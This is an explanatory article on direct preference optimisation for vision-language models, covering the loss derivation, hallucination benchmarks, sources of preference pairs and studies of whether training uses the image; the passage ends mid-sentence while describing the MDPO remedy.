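# Preference optimisation for vision-language models: on-policy and off-policy data

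## What is direct preference optimisation, and what does an image add?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. For each prompt, the training data contain two answers, one of which a judge (a person, a model or a classifier) rated above the other. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs neither a reward model nor any sampling during training. Researchers soon applied it to vision-language models, which take an image and text and write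 text. Their main aim was to reduce hallucinations, which are statements about the image that the image does not support.

### How a vision-language model writes an answer

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical vision-language model as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A connector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then produces the answer from the image vectors and the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model used in much of this research. Its encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and its language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

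Developers usually train a vision-language model in three stages, as *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes. They pretrain the image encoder and the language model separately, align the two on pairs of images and captions, and then fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images. The last stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Preference training normally starts from the fine-tuned model.

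The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image $m$, the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y\mid x,m)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})$$

If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the three-token answer has probability 0.36. These products become tiny for long answers, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of this answer is about −1.02. The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, which is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers.

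Every factor in the product depends on the image, but also on the preceding words and on what the language model learned from text. The model can therefore give an answer that fits the sentence but not the image. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a photograph of a riderless motorcycle parked at the side of a road. When asked for the rider's gender, the original LLaVA replied that the rider was a woman, and a version with additional fine-tuning said a man.

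Li and colleagues tested several early models on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 categories of object. On average, about half of the objects that the models invented were among the ten most common in the dataset. Models also make errors about things other than objects. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected about 1,400 model answers, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes. The rest concerned actions and miscellaneous errors.

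### From comparisons to a loss

DPO needs some account of how comparisons arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the judge picks the higher reward more often the wider the gap:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,m)=\frac{e^{r(x,m,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,m,y_1)}+e^{r(x,m,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,m,y_1)-r(x,m,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change this chance, and the derivation depends on that.

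RLHF estimates $r$ from the comparisons and then looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from where training began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,m,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,m)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

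$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\|Q]=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If $P$ gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while $Q$ gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as $Q$'s probability for an answer approaches zero while $P$'s does not. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

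This maximisation has an exact solution. Writing the divergence out as an average over the policy's own answers and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,m,y)\right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing that product by its sum over all answers, $Z(x,m)$, makes it a proper probability distribution:

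$$\pi^*(y\mid x,m)=\frac{1}{Z(x,m)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,m,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

We now minimise the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z$. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward, and grows faster when the constant $\beta$ is smaller. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73% with $\beta=1$ and above 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, and from this Yang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot train a model to produce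 some answers written by others.

The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. The step that makes DPO work is to solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,m,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}+\beta\log Z(x,m)$$

Both answers in a preference pair share the same prompt and image, so they share the same $Z$. In the Bradley-Terry formula, where only the gap counts, it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of two language models, and training can fit it to the data directly. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss, averaged over all pairs, is

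$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,m)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training. Each term of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an answer's implicit reward, and the difference between the two is the margin.

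### One pair, worked through

For the photograph of the parked motorcycle, the chosen answer is that nobody is riding it, and the rejected answer is that the rider is a woman. The log-probabilities below are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper.

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy after some training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
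| Chosen | −12 | −10 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Rejected | −9 | −14 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. The logistic function gives $\sigma(0.7)\approx 0.668$, and the loss is $-\log 0.668\approx 0.403$. Before training, the policy and reference model were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was $-\log 0.5\approx 0.693$. The reference model initially favoured the false answer (−9 against −12), but this did not affect the starting loss because DPO scores changes from the reference model rather than the absolute ranking.

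The loss also does not depend on whether the chosen answer became more likely. If the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen to −14 and that of the rejected one to −18, the implicit rewards would be −0.2 and −0.9. The margin would still be 0.7 and the loss would be the same, although the chosen answer would have lost about 86% of its probability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *MDPO* that the chosen answer often becomes less likely when vision-language models train with DPO.

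The size of each update also depends on the margin, because the gradient weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. For the motorcycle pair, the logistic factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.33 when the margin reaches 0.7. Pairs therefore contribute less as the policy separates them better.

In the DPO loss, the image is part of the prompt, and all four log-probabilities are conditioned on the same image. The loss therefore compares two responses to one image, and a policy can lower it by using any difference between the responses, whether or not that difference depends on the image.

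### Online or offline, on-policy or off-policy

People often confuse two distinctions about training data, one based on when the data is produced and the other on who or what produces it. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) call a method offline if the preference pairs exist before training starts, and online if the model produces new answers during training for a judge to compare. An answer is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained, or in practice from a recent checkpoint of it. It is off-policy if another model, a person or a script wrote or edited it.

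Offline training can start with on-policy answers. In the DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, developers sample both answers from the reference model, collect judgements and only then train. The answers become less on-policy as training changes the model. Amirloo and colleagues point out that a fixed dataset takes no account of these changes, even when the same model wrote it. Most public datasets are off-policy from the start because their answers come from elsewhere. VLFeedback, for example, holds 80,000 examples with answers from 12 vision-language models, judged by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Rafailov and colleagues anticipated this reuse of existing data and suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data.

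Amirloo and colleagues also tried fully online training, with a larger LLaVA model judging fresh samples, and a mixture that drew on the fixed dataset half the time and on the current model the other half. The mixture is partly online and partly off-policy, so no single label describes it. Surveys still tend to treat "online" and "on-policy" as the same thing. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes online DPO as "ensuring on-policy learning", which is true only if the policy itself generates the new answers.

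"On-policy" has a wider use as well, and it matters because an influential paper in this area adopts it. In reinforcement learning, data count as on-policy only until the next update of the model that produced them. Yang and colleagues instead count an answer as on-policy if

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)>\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold. Their reason is that fine-tuning does not greatly change which answers a model is likely to give. This definition makes authorship irrelevant: a sentence by a human annotator qualifies if the reference model could plausibly have written it. By the same logic they treat a reference answer from a dataset as on-policy if the model saw it during SFT.

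### How close an answer is to the model

The threshold is harder to apply than it looks. A 60-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of about 0.6 has a total probability of roughly one in ten trillion, even if the model itself just wrote it. Longer answers have lower totals simply because they are longer. Researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens $L$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})$$

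This is the average log-probability per token. A value of −0.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.61, and −1.5 to 0.22. The closer the average is to zero, the more the answer resembles the model's own writing. Yang and colleagues computed it for 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised, to see whether training had made the model likely to produce the revised versions.

An average log-probability can hide a very unlikely token that matters. Suppose that 59 tokens of an answer have a log-probability of −0.1 each and one has −10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The average is still high, at −0.27. Corrections of hallucinations often follow this pattern because they change only a small part of the answer. In the data of Yu and colleagues, answers averaged 64 words, and annotators changed fewer than three segments per answer on average. The average log-probability is therefore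 a better guide to whether a whole answer suits the model than to whether the model would ever produce a particular correction. It is a diagnostic and not part of the standard DPO loss, which uses the sum over tokens.

### How researchers count hallucinations

Four benchmarks recur in this literature. Two score open-ended image descriptions with variants of CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a 2018 metric that compares the objects mentioned in a caption with a list of the objects in the image.

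Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, applied the idea to 1,004 images, each with the prompt "Describe this image." A script extracts the nouns from the answer, discards those that are not on the benchmark's list of objects, and compares the rest with human annotations. Four numbers result:

- CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image.
- Cover is the share of annotated objects that the answer mentions.
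- HalRate (Hal in the original paper) is the share of answers with at least one object that is not there.
- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a separate list of absent things which the scene makes easy to imagine.

Suppose the annotators of the motorcycle photograph listed a motorcycle, a road, a tree, a wall and a sign, and marked a person as something a model was likely to invent. An answer that mentions a motorcycle, a road, a person and a helmet would have a CHAIR of 50%, a Cover of 40% and a Cog of 25%, and it would count towards HalRate. Cover is needed because a model can easily improve the other three scores by mentioning less. AMBER also has a set of yes/no questions, but preference-training papers mostly report results on the descriptions. AMBER's vocabulary has 337 objects, compared with COCO's 80 categories (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic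 Hallucination Detection*, 2025).

Object HalBench works in much the same way on COCO images. Yu and colleagues gave it the form now in common use, with eight differently worded requests for a detailed description. It measures the share of answers that mention an absent object (the answer level, or CHAIRs) and the share of object mentions that are wrong (the object level, or CHAIRi). AMBER's CHAIR also measures the share of wrong object mentions, but *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the two benchmarks average it differently. AMBER scores each answer separately and averages the scores, while Object HalBench pools the mentions from all answers before calculating the share. If one answer has one wrong mention out of two and another has none wrong out of 18, AMBER's method gives 25% and Object HalBench's gives 5%.

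Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench from 96 open-ended questions about images, covering eight question types and 12 object topics. They chose questions that an early LLaVA model answered badly. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-written one and with labels for the image, then scores it from zero to six. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that score below three.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks models yes/no questions, such as "Is there a car in the image?", instead of scoring their descriptions. Li and colleagues designed it after finding that LLaVA's CHAIR score rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they just reworded the request for a caption. POPE has six questions for each of 500 images, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen at random in one version. In the "popular" version they are common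 objects, and in the "adversarial" version they are the ones that most often appear with the objects in the image. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50% on both, and one of the five models in the original test answered "yes" to every question in two of the three versions.

### Why so many experiments use LLaVA-1.5

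The table shows LLaVA-1.5's scores before any preference training. Yang and colleagues measured them using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

| Measure | Better | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER CHAIR | lower | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| AMBER Cover | higher | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| AMBER HalRate | lower | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| AMBER Cog | lower | 4.2% | 3.3% |
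| Object HalBench, answer level | lower | 55.7% | 51.0% |
| Object HalBench, object level | lower | 16.0% | 13.7% |
| MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | higher | 2.01 | 2.48 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | lower | 61% | 52% |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial | higher | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| POPE precision, adversarial | higher | 89.1% | 90.3% |

These figures suggest that LLaVA-1.5 is popular as a test bed partly because it hallucinates often enough for an improvement to show clearly. It is also openly available, small enough for a university laboratory to retrain, and trained on known amounts of data, with 558,000 image-text pairs for alignment followed by 665,000 instruction examples. Researchers probably also kept using it because, once several groups had published results on it, a new method needed LLaVA-1.5 scores for comparison. The main results table in *MDPO* already lists seven earlier methods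 on the 7-billion-parameter version.

Even for this one model, scores can differ between papers. In *MDPO*, Wang and colleagues measured an object-level rate of 15.9% on Object HalBench for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, close to the figure above, but they also quote 25.2% from other work. That gap is wider than many of the gains reported for new methods, so comparisons are safest within a single paper. The convention of testing on this model has nonetheless lasted, and *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B three years after its release.

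## Where do preference pairs for images come from?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers made preference pairs for images in four main ways. They ranked answers from a pool of models, corrected a model's own answers, inserted errors into correct answers, or sampled two answers from the model and had a judge compare them. The methods differ in where each answer comes from, and therefore in which answers are off-policy.

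Take an invented photograph of a desk with a laptop, a notebook and a green lamp on it, and the prompt "Describe this image." The model in training recognises the laptop and the lamp, but it tends to report a computer mouse where the notebook is. The four methods might produce these pairs:

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who decides | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a pool of models | "This workspace has a laptop, a notebook and a green lamp." (another model) | "A man is typing on a laptop in an office." (a third model) | A strong model rates both | Usually both |
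| Correcting the model | "A laptop and a green lamp stand on a desk, with a notebook beside them." (edited) | "A laptop and a green lamp stand on a desk, with a mouse beside them." (the model itself) | The person or model that finds the error | Chosen answer |
| Inserting errors | "On the desk are a laptop, a notebook and a green lamp." (existing dataset) | "On the desk are a laptop, a notebook and a red lamp." (edited by another model) | Nobody, because the edit settles it | Both, though the wider definition counts the chosen answer as on-policy if the model saw it during SFT |
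| Sampling the model twice | "A laptop and a green lamp stand on a desk, with a mouse beside them." (the model itself) | "A laptop, a mouse and a cup of coffee stand on a desk." (the model itself) | A person or another model | Neither |

### Ranking answers from a pool of models

The VLFeedback dataset first appeared in *Silkie* (2023). *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with 82,400 instructions, 67,000 images and 399,400 preference pairs. For each instruction, the researchers collected answers from at least four models drawn at random from a pool of 12, which included LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V. GPT-4V then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. In each pair, the researchers labelled the answer with the higher average rating as chosen, and they dropped ties.

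Training Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs produced Silkie, which scored 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, up from 2.89 for Qwen-VL-Chat, although its answers were slightly longer. Qwen-VL-Chat was also one of the 12 models in the pool, so a few of the answers in the training data were on-policy. If four models, chosen with equal probability, answered each instruction, about a third of the instructions would have an answer from Qwen-VL-Chat.

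Answers from different models differ in length, tone and format as well as accuracy, and DPO can learn from any of these differences. Li, Xie and colleagues tested two shortcuts by ignoring GPT-4V's ratings and always choosing either the longest answer or GPT-4V's own. On the perception part of MME, a general benchmark for vision-language models, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1,439 before DPO and 1,540 after DPO with the real ratings. Choosing the longest answer reduced the original score to 1,334, and choosing GPT-4V's answer reduced it to 1,210, because the model then gave detailed answers when the question asked for a particular format. The ratings therefore contained useful information beyond an answer's length and which model wrote it.

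Averaging the three ratings can also favour the less faithful answer. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, and beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4.

GPT-4V also makes mistakes as a judge. On 200 comparisons, it agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Some disagreements arose because it had misread the image. Yu and colleagues had people check GPT-4V's own answers, and 45.9% contained obvious hallucinations. That is a high error rate for a model whose ratings serve as the standard, although judging an answer may be easier than writing one.

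### Correcting the model's own answer

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to edit answers from Muffin, another vision-language model. Each edited answer became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. The researchers preferred editing to ranking because long answers often have different strengths and errors, so annotators could not agree on which was better. Even when annotators agreed, the preferred answer could still contain errors.

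In their analysis, the difference between two answers combines what people really prefer, superficial habits that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. An edit leaves most of the text unchanged, so it removes much of the superficial and random variation. In the desk example, the two answers differ only in the words "notebook" and "mouse".

Amirloo and colleagues note that the public version of RLHF-V has since grown to 5,700 pairs with answers from several models. A researcher who trains LLaVA on it is therefore using mostly or entirely off-policy answers.

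*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human editor with GPT-4. Its method, HA-DPO, starts with a model's descriptions of images from Visual Genome, a dataset with human labels for the objects, attributes and relationships in each image. GPT-4 checks each description against these labels and corrects it. At first the corrections also changed the style, and a model trained on them became less fluent until it repeated the same word or sentence. GPT-4 therefore rewrote both the original and the corrected answer in its own style. This removed the difference in style, but it also made both answers off-policy. The final dataset had about 16,000 pairs from 2,000 images.

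GPT-4 was fairly accurate at detecting hallucinations. In a check of about 250 sentences, 88.8% of those it marked as hallucinated really were, when it had only the Visual Genome labels to go by. The false positives were often due to incomplete labels. Training reduced the share of hallucinated sentences in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions only from 36.7% to 34.0%.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, separated finding errors from fixing them. GPT-4 and GPT-4V labelled a small set of sentences, and the researchers trained an open model on these labels to detect hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5-13B then rewrote each answer using the detector's list of errors. The researchers estimated that 16,000 pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $1,600 using GPT-4V and $4,800 using human annotators. Their full method, HSA-DPO, also gives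 more weight to severe errors.

The detector was essential. Training on the pairs with ordinary DPO reduced LLaVA-1.5's answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 6.7%. When LLaVA rewrote its answers without the detector's list, the rate after training was 42.1%, not far below the 46.3% that Xiao and colleagues report for the untrained model. LLaVA could apparently fix errors that the detector had located, but seldom found them on its own.

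Correction thus depends on a reliable detector, and it may introduce words that the model would hardly ever produce. Yang and colleagues regard this second problem as the main flaw of all three methods. Their 2025 successor, OPA-DPO, also uses GPT-4V to correct answers, but fine-tunes the model on the corrections before DPO.

### Inserting errors into a correct answer

POVID, the method introduced in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024), starts with 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset already used in LLaVA's SFT. The dataset's answers become the chosen ones, and GPT-4V writes the rejected ones by adding plausible mistakes. In descriptions, the mistakes are objects that often appear with those in the picture, false relationships between objects, and wrong attributes such as colours. For a photograph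 of two men in a boat with a television, GPT-4V added fishing poles. In reasoning questions, it changed the reasoning and, where necessary, the conclusion. A second stage makes further rejected answers by adding noise to the image.

HALVA, another method from this period, changes individual phrases in correct descriptions. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) still uses it as a baseline for its own method, SANTA.

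Inserting errors into an answer requires no judge, but it assumes the original answer is correct. Yu and colleagues point out that ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote most visual instruction data from text annotations of the images, and that the data inevitably contains hallucinations, so some of the answers treated as correct are wrong.

Yang and colleagues object mainly to the rejected answers, because the errors in them are not the model's own. In the desk example, training makes the model less likely to describe a red lamp, although it already had the colour right, and does not directly address the mouse. The objection is weaker when the inserted errors resemble the model's own, which is presumably why Zhou and colleagues asked for objects that often appear together. Realism does seem to matter, since the trained model performed worse when Amirloo and colleagues used a weaker model to insert errors,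 or added sentences that made the error easy to spot.

### Sampling both answers from the model

For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 human comparisons between answers sampled from LLaVA. Crowdworkers chose the answer that matched the image better and had fewer hallucinations. Sun and colleagues then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for RLHF. RLAIF-V (2024) also samples both answers from the model, but it uses another model as the judge and trains with DPO instead.

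These pairs contain the model's real errors in its own words, but both answers may contain the same error. Both descriptions of the desk mention a mouse, so preferring the one without the coffee does little to train the model to stop mentioning the mouse. Yang and colleagues argue that this is why RLAIF-V needs a lot of data and several rounds of training. A judge with the same tendency might prefer answers that mention a mouse, which would make the problem worse.

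*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) presents ViPSy as an improvement on earlier sampling methods. ViPSy gives the model a hint about what is visible in the image and samples several answers. If the hint mentions a notebook in the image, for example, at least one of the answers is more likely to be correct. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then picks a better and a worse answer from the samples. The prompt used during DPO does not include the hint.

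Nam and Jeong also compared published methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Object HalBench, the original model hallucinated in 51.3% of its answers. The rate was 41.3% for HALVA, 39.0% for HA-DPO, 31.6% for POVID, 8.6% for RLAIF-V and 4.0% for ViPSy. It was 52.6% for LLaVA-RLHF, even though its comparisons also came from LLaVA's own answers, so sampling from the model is not enough on its own. The methods also differ in their judges, training procedures and amounts of data, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of where the answers came from.

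### Testing the datasets on one model

Amirloo and colleagues, at Apple, removed some of these differences by training the same model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, with DPO on three public datasets. They used each dataset in full and then a random sample of 5,000 examples from it. For MMHal-Bench, they gave the judge, GPT-4o, the image because the original text-only judge was often wrong. LLaVA-Bench measures how helpful open-ended answers are, and object recall is the share of labelled objects that a description mentions. Higher scores are better on all four measures.

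| Training data | Examples | POPE | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback | 80,000 | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 66.7 |
| VLFeedback | 5,000 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 73.5 |
| POVID | 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

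No dataset was best on everything. POVID did best on POPE, even with 5,000 examples, so errors inserted by another model can be useful for training. RLHF-V had the best MMHal-Bench scores but made answers much less helpful. Its recall also dropped, which suggests that the model avoided some hallucinations by mentioning less.

More data did not always help. Compared with the small sample, the full VLFeedback dataset raised the score on LLaVA-Bench by more than seven points but lowered it on POPE by more than four. Li, Xie and colleagues had found more encouraging results with Qwen-VL-Chat. Its scores hardly changed with less than a fifth of VLFeedback, but its score on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, rose from 45.1 with a fifth of the data to 49.9 with all of it.

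Amirloo and colleagues next varied the parts of a pair, always with 5,000 examples. They first replaced VLFeedback's rejected answers with copies of the chosen answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. Keeping this change, they then restricted the prompts to ones LLaVA had already seen during SFT. Finally, with those prompts, they took all the chosen answers from either GPT-4V or LLaVA-1.5.

| Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
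|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranked pairs | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Rejected answers with inserted errors | 85.6 | 3.33 | 86.7 | 68.7 |
| The same, familiar prompts only | 87.6 | 2.96 | 86.6 | 70.4 |
| Familiar prompts, GPT-4V's chosen answers | 86.8 | 3.02 | 86.8 | 69.1 |
| Familiar prompts, LLaVA-1.5's chosen answers | 87.5 | 3.01 | 88.6 | 70.1 |

Changing the rejected answers improved scores on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench but lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.2 to 38.0. Familiar prompts raised the POPE score and lowered the MMHal-Bench score, so new prompts had no consistent advantage. Chosen answers from GPT-4V worked no better than those from LLaVA-1.5, which is weaker than the model being trained, LLaVA-1.6. The reason may be that LLaVA-1.5 writes more like LLaVA-1.6 than GPT-4V does, but the experiment did not measure similarity in style. GPT-4V had also ranked the LLaVA-1.5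 answers first in the pool, so they were not a random sample of that model's output. The study reports the best result for each dataset from a search over training settings, and differences of a point or less may not mean much.

In a further experiment, Amirloo and colleagues showed how easily a model can learn the wrong thing from edited pairs. They trained reward models based on LLaVA-1.5-7B to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, then tested them on unseen pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

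| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V | Accuracy on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |

The reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V did far worse than chance on each other's data. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to recognise edited text. The edited answer is the rejected one in POVID but the chosen one in RLHF-V, so a model that relies on detecting edits will do well on one dataset and badly on the other. It could do this without using the image, and the DPO loss does not prevent a model from learning the same shortcut.

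## Does a preference pair teach the model to use the image?

A correctly labelled preference pair can fail to teach the model to use the image. If the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be longer or less plausible than the chosen ones, or differ in style, the model can lower the DPO loss by avoiding such answers, whatever the image shows.

### Two pairs about one photograph

The desk photograph from the previous section shows a laptop, a notebook and a green lamp. Here are two invented pairs for it:

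- For "What is beside the laptop?", the chosen answer is "A notebook is beside the laptop." The rejected answer is "There is a penguin beside the laptop, which adds a charming touch to the scene."
- For "What colour is the lamp?", the chosen answer is "The lamp is green." The rejected answer is "The lamp is red."

A reader needs the image to choose the preferred answer in the second pair, but can choose correctly in the first without it, because a penguin is unlikely to be beside a laptop and the rejected answer is wordier.

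We can measure the difference in a trained model by calculating the margin with the image in the input and again without it. The numbers below are invented, with $\beta=0.1$ as before.

| Pair | Image | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook or penguin | shown | +2 | −6 | 0.8 |
| Notebook or penguin | removed | +2 | −5 | 0.7 |
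| Green or red | shown | +3 | −4 | 0.7 |
| Green or red | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the penguin pair, the loss fell from 0.69 before training to 0.37 with the image and 0.40 without it, so nearly all of the improvement came from the text. For the lamp pair, the loss without the image is still 0.69.

We can write this split exactly. Let $s(y)$ be the amount that the image adds to an answer's log-probability:

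$$s(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,m)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The margin is then the sum of a part that exists without the image and a part that depends on it:

$$\text{margin}=\text{margin without image}+\beta\Big[\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big)-\big(s_\theta(y_l)-s_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss depends only on the total, so nothing in it favours the second part over the first.

Even the lamp pair does not force the model to use the image if it is the only pair of its kind, because the model could learn to call all lamps green. Suppose the dataset also has a photograph of a red lamp, with the same question and the two answers swapped. A model that ignores images gives one pair a margin of $z$ and the other a margin of $-z$. If $z=0.7$, the losses are 0.40 and 1.10, and their average of 0.75 is above the starting loss of 0.69. The same is true for any nonzero $z$, so the model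 can improve on both pairs only by using the image. Whether a pair teaches the model to use the image therefore depends partly on the rest of the dataset.

The gap $s$ is also useful for finding errors. In *BTS*, Shin (2026) calculated it for LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes/no answers on POPE. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower $s$ than a randomly chosen right one 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the version of POPE.

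### Training with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang and colleagues tested how much the images contribute to DPO. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, the first version of VLFeedback. They then repeated the training with all images removed. The two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better. Adding more pairs also did not help ordinary DPO.

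Wang and colleagues call this problem "unconditional preference", meaning that the model learns which answers are better in general, regardless of the image. Their result is good evidence that DPO can achieve its usual gain on this dataset without images, but that gain was small. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a test of 96 questions, so there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to. Two models with the same average score may also have learned different things.

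The experiment also does not show that a model trained with DPO ignores the image when it answers. Wang and colleagues give examples in which Bunny accepted a false statement in the question or guessed, but examples cannot show how often this happens. The result comes from one small model and one dataset. Silkie's answers come from 12 models with different styles, so it probably has more text cues than a dataset of small corrections.

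### Keeping the answer and changing the image

The remedy in *MDPO* is an extra loss that compares two images instead of two answers. It pairs the chosen answer with the original image $m$ and with a worse image $m'$, which is a random crop of less than 20% of the original:

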